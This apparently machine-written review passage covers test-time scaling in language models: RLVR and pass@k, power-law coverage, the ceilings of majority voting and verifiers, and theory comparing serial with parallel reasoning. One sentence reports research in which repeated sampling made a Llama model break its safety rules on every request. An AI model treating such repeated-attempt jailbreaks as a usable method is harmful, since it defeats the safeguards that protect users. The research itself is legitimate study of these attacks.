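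Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Average pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, barely more than the typical variation between runs. Coverage apparently fell much more, by 39 points, on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. However, the paper reports an average of 654 lost problems in this group and only 201 overall. Those counts can't both describe the same test, so it is unclear how concentrated the losses were.

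The proposed remedy worked better than ordinary GRPO in all three runs. The training program first draws eight answers to each problem from the base model. If none is right, it replaces the usual reward for that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised average pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, so RLVR doesn't have to reduce coverage to improve the first answer.

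But rare right answers can't be the whole explanation. Yang points out that any theory based only on the starting success rate predicts the same result for both AIME problems. At a rate of 11%, a group of eight answers would include a right one about 60% of the time. Both problems were also in the test set, so the loss must have come from what the model learned on other problems.

Yang tested the small mathematics model on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest ones. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at $k = 4{,}096$, although only one of these crossovers met the strict criterion. But a version fine-tuned on reference solutions to 1,405 problems solved more than the base model at every $k$, including 24 more at $k = 4{,}096$. Its pass@1 rose only about half as much as with GRPO.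 It also kept about twice as many different answers per problem, so greater variety may explain some of its advantage at high $k$.

### What pass@k can show about ability

If a base model overtakes a trained one at $k = 200$, it solves more of the problems at least once in 200 attempts. This matters to anyone who can reliably check many answers, but it doesn't show that the base model reasons better. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from more attempts, even if it gets far more problems right on the first.

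A score of zero does not show that a model lacks an ability. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 almost always will. With 4,096 attempts, the first model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 4% chance. Yang found that forecasts for $k = 4{,}096$ based on 256 samples per problem could not even reliably predict which model would score higher.

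A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. If ability means a pass@k above zero for some $k$, training can hardly ever add any. The question therefore has a useful answer only for numbers of attempts that someone could actually make. The open comparisons use at most a few thousand attempts and models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much heavier training does to the largest models.

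A rise in pass@k doesn't establish what changed inside the model either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through training. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still describe this as sharpening, partly because probes of the model's hidden states detected planted arithmetic errors equally well throughout. Both results are thin evidence, since the increase in pass@256 amounts to three problems out of 128 and the first version they tested had already had 200 steps of training. But the probes give no sign that RLVR made this model better at recognising mistakes.

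Pass@k counts each chain of thought as one attempt, however many conjectures it contains. Training can raise pass@1 by improving the first conjecture, or by making the model check it and try another when it fails. If the check is good enough, pass@1 can rise even if the conjectures don't improve. In either case, the base model could still overtake the trained one with enough separate samples, so we can't tell from a crossover which kind of improvement occurred. Measuring how much the checks contribute requires experiments that change them.

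## Parallel sampling and its ceilings

Parallel sampling, which means drawing several independent answers to a problem, can raise accuracy without changing the model. It has two separate ceilings, because a right answer has to appear among the samples and some rule has to select it. Drawing more samples keeps raising the chance that a right answer appears, though by less and less. Selecting an answer by vote usually stops improving after a few dozen samples.

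### Why coverage grows slowly

Brown and colleagues found that drawing more samples can raise coverage a great deal. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs at the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. For several models, each tenfold increase in samples added roughly the same amount to coverage.

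Coverage grows much more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets an average MATH problem right 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A simple case shows how hard problems slow the curve. Suppose the success rates on a test's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ samples is then

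$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The average success rate is 50%, and ten samples leave 9% of the problems unsolved. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 50%, ten samples would leave only 0.1%. Each halving of the unsolved share takes about twice as many samples, because the easier problems are solved early and those that remain have lower and lower success rates.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved a general version in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If the density of success rates $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of problems unsolved after $k$ samples eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Under mild conditions, a power law also implies such a tail of very hard problems. The even spread above has $b = 1$. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples when $b = 0.5$ and sixteen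 times as many when $b = 0.25$.

The data fit this explanation. In Brown's samples from a family of small models, the chance of failure on each MATH problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average over problems followed a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules. One Llama model broke them on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

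Researchers now use the spread of difficulty across problems to forecast coverage from fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a flexible curve, the beta distribution, to the number of successes on each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the same distribution to decide how to train a model that will answer each question many times. They recommend a much smaller model trained on far more text than usual, though they tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Modelling difficulty doesn't always give better forecasts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, it predicted coverage on MATH and contest programming at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for a power law fitted directly to the coverage curve.

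### The limit of majority vote

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that one sample ends in answer $a$. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches $p(a)$, so the answer with the highest probability eventually wins. On a single problem, the accuracy of the vote therefore tends to 1 if the model's most common answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole test,

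$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \text{accuracy of the vote} = \text{share of problems whose most common answer is right}$$

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this by adding up the probabilities that each other answer gets at least as many votes as the most likely one. Each of these probabilities falls exponentially with $n$, and falls faster when the gap in likelihood between the two answers is larger.

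In a hypothetical problem A, the right answer has a probability of 40%, and four wrong answers have 15% each. In problem B, the right answer has 30%, one wrong answer has 45%, and the other 25% is spread over many rare answers. Ties in the table are broken at random.

| Samples | A: vote is right | A: coverage | B: vote is right | B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 55% | 92% | 33% | 83% |
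| 64 | about 99% | almost 100% | about 8% | almost 100% |
| 256 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 0.2% | almost 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model is usually wrong on both problems. Voting solves problem A because the model's wrong answers rarely agree. On problem B, voting helps slightly at first by outvoting the rare answers, but with more samples the common error becomes almost certain to win.

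*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that $4/(p_1 - p_2)^2$ samples are enough to identify the most common answer with about 95% confidence, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two answers. That is 64 samples for problem A and about 180 for problem B, but 10,000 when the top two answers are two percentage points apart.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found the same split when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. Coverage reached 88%, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at about 45% by 64 samples. The right answer had more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems, so on most of the problems that voting solved, it won without a majority, as in problem A. In Brown and colleagues' Llama samples on MATH, described earlier, going from 100 to 10,000 samples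 raised coverage by more than 15 points but raised the best result from voting or a scoring model by less than one point.

Problems like B can even be in the majority. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Voting can still raise average accuracy if it gains more on the other problems than it loses on these. Choosing the best number of samples for each problem in hindsight would have beaten a single answer by 14 to 17 points. But three signals failed to show which problems to vote on: agreement among the samples, the model's average uncertainty while writing each sample, and its margin for the answer token over the alternatives.

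Making the samples more varied doesn't reliably help a vote either. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any increase in the probability of the right answer raises coverage, but with many samples it improves a vote only if the right answer becomes more likely than every other answer.

On hard mathematics, current reasoning models can have as much trouble producing the right answer as selecting it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A majority vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. Perfect selection would therefore have corrected only 43% of the vote's errors, because in the rest no sample was right. More samples would presumably have included the right answer in more cases.

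### Why samples from one model share errors

Separate samples don't influence each other. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions with the same Llama model and found that its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. But every sample comes from the same parameters and the same question. If a misconception gives one wrong answer a 45% probability, that answer has the same probability in every sample, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of it.

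One way to measure the problem is to check how often two randomly chosen wrong answers agree. They agree 25% of the time on problem A and about 41% of the time on problem B, where the common error makes up 45 of every 70 wrong answers.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers agree in two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. With reasoning on, wrong answers agreed more often in all ten combinations of model and test. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had failed at least twice. A chain of thought may remove careless slips, which vary from sample to sample, so that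 more of the remaining errors come from misconceptions that lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

This did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples cut the error rate of a single answer by about a quarter, with or without reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers further, as it did in Yang's experiments with GRPO. A wrong answer that was already the most common then becomes even harder to outvote.

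Adding a second model helps only modestly, because models tend to fail on the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on MATH and found that their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the samples between the two models added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added 5 if their failures had been unrelated. Even with 175 different systems for fixing software, 26 of the 500 problems in a standard test remained unsolved.

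### What a scorer adds

In best-of-$n$ selection, a scoring model rates every sample and the system submits the one with the highest score. This method can choose a right answer that appears only once. With a perfect scorer, ten samples would solve problem B 97% of the time.

A real scorer also gives some wrong answers its top score. As the number of samples grows, the winner comes more and more reliably from the very top of the range, so accuracy tends towards the share of right answers among the top-scoring samples. Suppose that on problem B, 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones get the highest possible score. The limit is then

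$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%$$

When the most likely answer is wrong, choosing the sample that a scorer rates highest beats a majority vote, whose accuracy tends to zero as samples are added. It is still far below coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. The limit depends on the few wrong answers that the scorer rates most highly, so a scorer that is good on average can still choose badly from a large set.

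How well a scorer works also depends heavily on the subject. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined a score that combines several judges and scoring models. Choosing the highest-scoring sample gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, the same score gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

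Asking for more verdicts also helps more on some benchmarks than on others. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts brought a gain of up to 4.8 points.

### Test suites and false acceptances

When a system resamples programs until one passes a set of tests, false acceptances cap its accuracy, as derived earlier. Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect by taking programs that passed a benchmark's original tests and running them on a much larger set of tests.

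Their results imply that resampling a weak model sometimes can't match one answer from a strong model, whatever the budget. This happens when

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{right}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{right} \mid \text{passes the tests})$$

The condition held for several of the weaker models when Stroebl and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o.

As noted earlier, Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs are wrong when the model is weaker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If all right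 programs pass, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Resampling the weak model could then reach only 88% accuracy, below the 90% the strong model gets on its first answer.

False acceptances also limit how many attempts are worth making. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten once wrong programs carried a penalty, and for some weak models it was zero. If several attempts at a problem have failed, the problem is probably hard, so the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

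Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 contest problems through the problems' tests, and on 35 problems at least one solution failed. If some correct solutions still pass, the main effect is that the model needs more samples.

Scores can also guide a solution while it is being written. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a search which keeps only the best-scoring unfinished solutions can converge on one that the scorer overrates, so widening the search may lower accuracy. Their method uses the scores to influence each step but leaves the choice partly to chance, then takes a vote over several finished solutions. On average, it was more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

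### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The scores that OpenAI reported for o1-ioi show how much a selection procedure can miss, even with a much stronger model. o1-ioi scored 156 points with 50 random programs per problem, 213 with 50 chosen by its selection procedure, and 362 with 10,000. All three scores use the contest's judging as an oracle, so the 156 points already reflect what 50 attempts can find. The selection procedure added 57 points to that, a little over a quarter of the 206 added by submitting 10,000 programs. The other points depended on programs that o1-ioi could write but its selection procedure could not reliably pick out.

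### Changing how the votes count

A majority vote can be weighted toward samples in which the model seems confident. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five sets of problems, with eight samples per problem, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when it chose differently it was right in 56.3% of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer's tokens, one of the measures of confidence, indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

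Testing whether an answer recurs works better. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model write the ending again. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones with all five models and on all four tests. On a set of olympiad science problems, gpt-oss-120b repeated right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%.

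Their rule gives extra weight to answers that recur. For a problem with only two possible answers, they proved that the weighted vote is right in the limit when

$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

where $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. With the rates above, the right answer needs a probability of only about 25%, instead of more than 50% in a plain vote.

These rates are averages over many wrong answers, and a very common wrong answer is harder to beat. On problem B, even a new chain would repeat the leading wrong answer 45% of the time, and an ending written from a chain that had already led to that answer should repeat it at least as often. If only recurring answers counted, the right answer would have to recur more than 67% of the time to win. The clearest benefit of the method so far is that it typically used 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy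 at which plain voting levels off.

Length is an even simpler signal. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, drew five answers to each of 400 AIME problems and submitted the shortest. R1's shortest answer was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a majority vote and 85.0% for a single answer. Two other models gave similar results. Since the shortest answer finishes first, the system can then stop generating the others. The rule also applies to programs, which are hard to put to a vote, but it raised R1's accuracy on them by only 2.7 points and changed the other two models' accuracy by less than a point.

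Ma and Zhang tried overruling the vote with new evidence. After a vote over 16 samples, they had the same model write eight more chains and replaced the answer if enough of those chains agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything, as one would expect if the new chains share the old errors. They then had the model write eight programs to solve the problem and ran them. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Requiring only five corrected 2.8 per 100 but made 0.7 wrong.

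Chains from a stronger model could also correct a weaker model's vote. But for the weakest of the three models, combining its 16 samples with the stronger model's eight chains was always less accurate than voting over those eight chains alone.

### The same number of samples for every problem

Most tests of parallel sampling use the same number of samples for every problem. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how many of these samples are unnecessary, using 84 combinations of four models, seven problem sets and three ways of choosing an answer. For each combination, they found the number of samples, up to 128, that gave the best overall accuracy when used for every problem. They compared this with the smallest number that gave the best accuracy on each individual problem. In 78 of the combinations, problems needed on average less than half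 as many samples as the shared number.

Problems that the model always or never solves gain nothing from a second sample, and a large vote lowers accuracy on problems like B. Problems like A keep improving as the vote grows, so they raise the number of samples that works best when every problem gets the same number.

Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor that uses the model's hidden states, before the model starts its answer, to estimate how many samples a problem needs. This cut both running time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

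When a test suite can check answers, a system can also adjust how many samples it draws as it goes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* simulated this on contest programming problems. Stopping at the first program that passed the tests saved 5% to 25% of the computation with almost the same accuracy. Spending the savings on problems that were still unsolved raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, because the models never solved most of these problems, however many samples they drew.

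## Serial reasoning and its ceilings

In serial reasoning, each step can use the results of earlier ones, whereas independent samples can't build on one another. If the fiftieth step of a solution needs the result of the forty-ninth, a sample that stops after ten steps can't reach it, and neither can a thousand samples of the same length.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks follow directly from the printed digits, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other, so someone has to work through them in order. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the stack.

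### The fixed depth of a single pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using what the layer before it produced. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, so a single pass allows 36 rounds of computation that build on each other, however long the question is. Widening the layers increases the computation in each round but leaves the number of rounds the same.

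A chain of thought gets around this limit because each new token takes another pass through the layers, and that pass can depend on everything written so far.

The complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a constant number of layers, polynomial size, and gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or majority. Transformers of fixed depth and limited precision stay within this class if they answer in one pass, but can go beyond it with a chain of thought.

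Running many steps in a row does not always let a model solve problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, refine a whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network used in each round is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the whole model is too, even with an unlimited number of rounds.

"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" proposes more broadly that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation can't replace it. It defines a problem as inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The system can carry out any computation,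 so there is probably no general way to find row 1,000 much faster than by working through the rows before it. This conclusion assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no fast parallel solution, which theorists widely believe but have not proved.

### Finding connections in a graph

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of thought with many short ones on a task about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The model receives the edges in random order, a starting vertex $s$, and two targets, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Exactly one target is connected to $s$, and the model has to say which. The researchers preferred this to asking whether two vertices are connected, because here there is always a path that proves the right answer.

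Their theorem covers transformers of bounded depth and limited precision, on graphs with $n$ vertices:

- A single chain of thought solves every such problem if its length can grow as a fixed power of $n$. The model can use it to search the graph step by step.
- If each chain has at most a constant number of tokens, a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains does no better in general than a coin flip, apart from an advantage that vanishes as $n$ grows.

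The second part holds because a constant number of tokens adds only a constant number of passes, so each short chain is still a constant-depth computation. A majority vote adds one more majority gate, which $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits allow, so the voting system stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If it could solve the connection task, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ would contain $\mathsf{L}$, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory (proportional to the logarithm of the input size). The theorem assumes that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain $\mathsf{L}$, so the voting system cannot solve the task.

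AI systems settled several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in October 2026, but the results closest to this assumption neither prove nor refute it. One refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives, not to hard problems in general. The result concerns running time, whereas the theorem depends on what constant-depth circuits can do. Another result, which the complexity theorist Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), proved that random choices add nothing to what a computer with logarithmic memory can solve. This shows that two other classes equal $\mathsf{L}$, but not whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains it. The headings of Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of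 that month's first large release, include no result on that question either. The theorem therefore still stands, conditional on the same assumption.

The result still concerns graphs that grow without limit, and it doesn't give the size at which a particular model fails. In principle, a network could double the distance it covers with each round of layers. It would first find which vertices are two steps apart, then four, then eight, and ten rounds would cover a path of 1,000 edges. The result therefore doesn't rule out a 36-layer model solving connectivity on graphs of ordinary size in one pass, if training produces this method. Connectivity isn't inherently serial in Liu's sense, because a depth that grows slowly with the size of the graph is enough to solve it.

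### Two paths and a coin flip

The theorem also does not cover chains of intermediate length. To study those, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that a chain of thought explores a graph locally, which rules out the doubling method. In their vertex query model, an algorithm learns about the graph only by querying one vertex at a time for its neighbours, and the number of queries represents the length of the chain.

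Their simplest example consists of two separate paths of length $L$ with shuffled labels. The starting vertex is at one end of a path, and the two targets are at the far end of that path and at an end of the other. An algorithm that makes $L - 1$ queries (99 when $L$ is 100) can always find the answer, but one that makes $(L-2)/2$ or fewer (49 when $L$ is 100) is right with probability exactly 1/2, the same as guessing.

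The first 49 queries don't help at all. Each query reveals at most two edges, so after 49 of them there is still some position along the paths where no query has revealed either path's edge. Cutting both paths there and swapping the far ends produces a new graph that is just as likely as the original and would have given the same reply to every query, but has the opposite answer.

If a model guesses at random between two answers, majority voting can't help, since the majority of even a million such guesses is right only half the time. Pass@$k$ would be high, but only because at least one guess is almost always right when $k$ is, say, ten.

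### The bridge graph

On the two paths, short chains fail because they can't explore far enough. A bridge graph is a row of junctions, with a short route and a long route from each junction to the next. The task again uses two copies, and the model has to identify the target in the same copy as $s$. Nothing at a junction shows which route is the short one, so a chain can be long enough for the shortest route through the graph and still almost always fail to find it.

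Suppose there are 20 such choices and the chain has just enough steps for the shortest route. The chain completes the path only if it guesses every choice correctly, which happens about once in a million attempts. Otherwise it can only guess between the two targets. If a checker can recognise a complete path, finding one takes about a million chains on average. Without a checker, a majority vote must rely on the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is only about one in a million. By the earlier estimate for finding the most common answer, $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$, this takes more than four trillion chains.

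Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the number of chains a vote needs still grows exponentially even when each chain can be somewhat longer than the shortest route. Their proof covers algorithms that query only vertices they have already reached, on graphs whose long routes are twice the length of the short ones. For a graph with 400 sections, their bounds imply that a chain 2.4 times as long as the shortest route can succeed more than 99.9% of the time, while a chain half that long beats a coin flip by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

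The researchers also trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. One model was trained on chains that listed only the shortest path. A second was trained on paths a search had found, which could include long routes but left out the dead ends. A third was trained on the full record of a depth-first search, which follows a route as far as it goes and then returns to the last junction with an untried option. All three were trained on the same number of tokens.

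On the largest graphs, the model trained on full searches always produced a valid route to a target. The model trained on search paths did so 11% of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths almost never did. At different graph sizes, this last model succeeded about as often as it would have by choosing at random at every junction, which works 1 time in 768 on the largest graphs. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one valid route would take about 1,800 independent chains. The model had seen only perfect solutions, so it had not learned how to recognise the short route in advance or what to do after a wrong turn.

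The second model sometimes recovered from a wrong turn, even though its training chains contained no backtracking. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own successful chains, its success rate on medium-sized graphs rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains grew longer. This resembles what happened when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, except that here a program checked the whole route. Rewarding only the final answer would have reinforced many lucky guesses, since half of all guesses are right.

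Larger models needed long chains too. Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters did no better than chance on a small bridge graph until they had about a thousand tokens, many of which they used to describe their approach. Voting began to help only after that point.

### Long running totals

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested serial work that requires no search. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words, then gave them words from it and asked them to keep a running total of the corresponding numbers. The procedure is obvious, so any failure comes from carrying it out.

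Even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers at once when they had to answer directly. With written reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 managed over 100. Among other 2025 reasoning models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with an accuracy of at least 80%.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether majority voting could replace the reasoning. They gave Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, two words at a time and took a majority vote over many direct answers, which together used about as many tokens as one chain of thought. The vote was slightly more accurate than a single direct answer but much less accurate than the chain of thought. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model.

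Adding a list of numbers is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so a transformer could in theory do it in one pass. The direct answers failed because these models had not learned how, not because their depth is fixed. A chain of thought can therefore help even where a parallel method exists.

To test a task more likely to be inherently serial, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices and asked for their product. Theorists generally believe that long products of such matrices are outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. A single multiplication is a short calculation, so this failure isn't evidence of a limit on serial depth either. It suggests that the models run into trouble long before they reach the limits the theory describes.

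### From constructed tasks to ordinary problems

These results prove that for some problems, no practical number of short chains can replace a long one, but they don't show how common such problems are. Liu and colleagues point out that their arguments concern the worst case. A problem may be serial in general even if most of the instances people care about have a parallel shortcut or a good enough approximate answer.

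A short attempt can also achieve more on an ordinary mathematics problem than on a bridge graph. GPT-4o solved 9% of the AIME problems with short chains of thought, so its attempts contained information that a vote or a checker could use. On the two paths, a chain that is too short contains none. Many competition problems have perhaps ten or twenty dependent steps, which fit in a chain of a few thousand tokens. Beyond that length, the theorems give no reason to prefer one chain of 30,000 tokens to several of 5,000.

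The exponential gap on the bridge graph also depends on the query model. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the query model has no direct theoretical backing, although their small models behaved much as it predicts. A reasoning model that can estimate which approach looks promising, as people do in mathematics, doesn't have to choose at random at every junction.

### Why wrong chains are longer

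Longer chains tend to be right less often than shorter ones on the same problem, even though dependent steps are valuable. Dinardi and colleagues, for example, raised R1's accuracy by submitting the shortest of five answers.

One explanation is that a model stops when it has an answer that passes its checks. If its chain of reasoning starts badly, the model rightly keeps rejecting its guesses, so the chain grows longer than one that starts well.

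A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all chains begin with a false assumption and never produce a right guess, while 20% of guesses in the other half are right. The check passes 90% of right guesses and 5% of wrong ones, and the model submits the first guess that passes. A chain that runs out of guesses before one passes counts as wrong.

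| Number of guesses | Accuracy of chains that stop at exactly this guess | Accuracy of all chains when this is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 9% |
| 5 | 55% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 37% |
| 20 | 8% | 41% |

Among finished chains, accuracy falls from 67% to 8% as length increases, because most long chains started from the false assumption. The extra guesses help in every chain that can still be saved, so limiting every chain to five guesses would lower overall accuracy from about 41% to 29%.

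Real plots of accuracy against length can also rise before they fall. Chains that stop before completing the necessary steps do badly, as on the two paths, and so do very long chains that never arrive at a workable approach. Accuracy is then highest at a middle length, even if stopping earlier would not have improved any of the chains.

To find out whether length itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to vary the length and measure the result. Shortening chains in the experiments described earlier raised accuracy slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others.

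### When further steps stop helping

Repeated revision can have a ceiling even if the model's memory and attention don't fail. By the revision rule given earlier, another round helps only while accuracy is below $r/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of wrong answers corrected and $d$ is the share of right answers made wrong. If these rates stay the same, accuracy levels off at that value.

In practice the repair rate is likely to fall, because the model fixes the easiest mistakes first, and accuracy can then decline. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 problems right at first and be able to repair only 10 of the other 40, fixing half of those remaining in each round. If each round also makes 1% of the right answers permanently wrong, accuracy rises to 67% after three rounds, then falls to 63% after ten and 57% after twenty, below the initial 60%.

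Sinha and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, but for a different reason. They told models to recheck their earlier total before adding each new number. This made Gemma models more accurate at first, but the rechecks filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can use at once, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it had without the rechecks. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly gained, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

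Long chains also give errors more chances to occur. If each step is right with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, $t$ steps are all right with probability $p^t$. This falls to one half after about

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps, or 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly extend how far a model can reason, and so can a modest ability to correct mistakes.

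Models that answered directly did worse than this formula suggests, because their error rate rose as they went on. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Larger models handled long histories better but were still affected by errors in them. Removing older turns from the context improved accuracy.

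Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were not affected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. This is encouraging but may not carry over to errors within a single chain of thought. The test kept the answers from previous turns but dropped the reasoning, so each turn began a fresh chain. In a single chain, a wrong intermediate result stays in the context along with the argument that led to it.

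A larger token budget can also be of little use if training hasn't taught a model how to use it, as Setlur and colleagues found when they gave their multiplication model 16 times its training limit. The small graph models trained on short routes also gained little from extra tokens. They had not learned how to continue when they didn't find the target early, because their training chains never contained that situation. The model trained on full searches had learned to return to a junction, so it could make use of more tokens.

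### Settling on an answer too early

A model that keeps revising its work may also stop changing its answer. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often this happens over repeated calls to a model. In each call, a program shows the model something from the previous call and asks for a new answer. A complete chain of thought happens within a single call, so their figures don't measure how often a model gets stuck within one chain. Wolf and colleagues' count of loops comes closer to measuring this.

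The researchers tested three procedures:

- In self-refine, the model criticises its previous answer and then revises it.
- In reasoning cache, it summarises its previous work and answers again using the summary.
- In recursive self-aggregation, each round contains 12 answers, and the model writes each new one after reading three from the round before.

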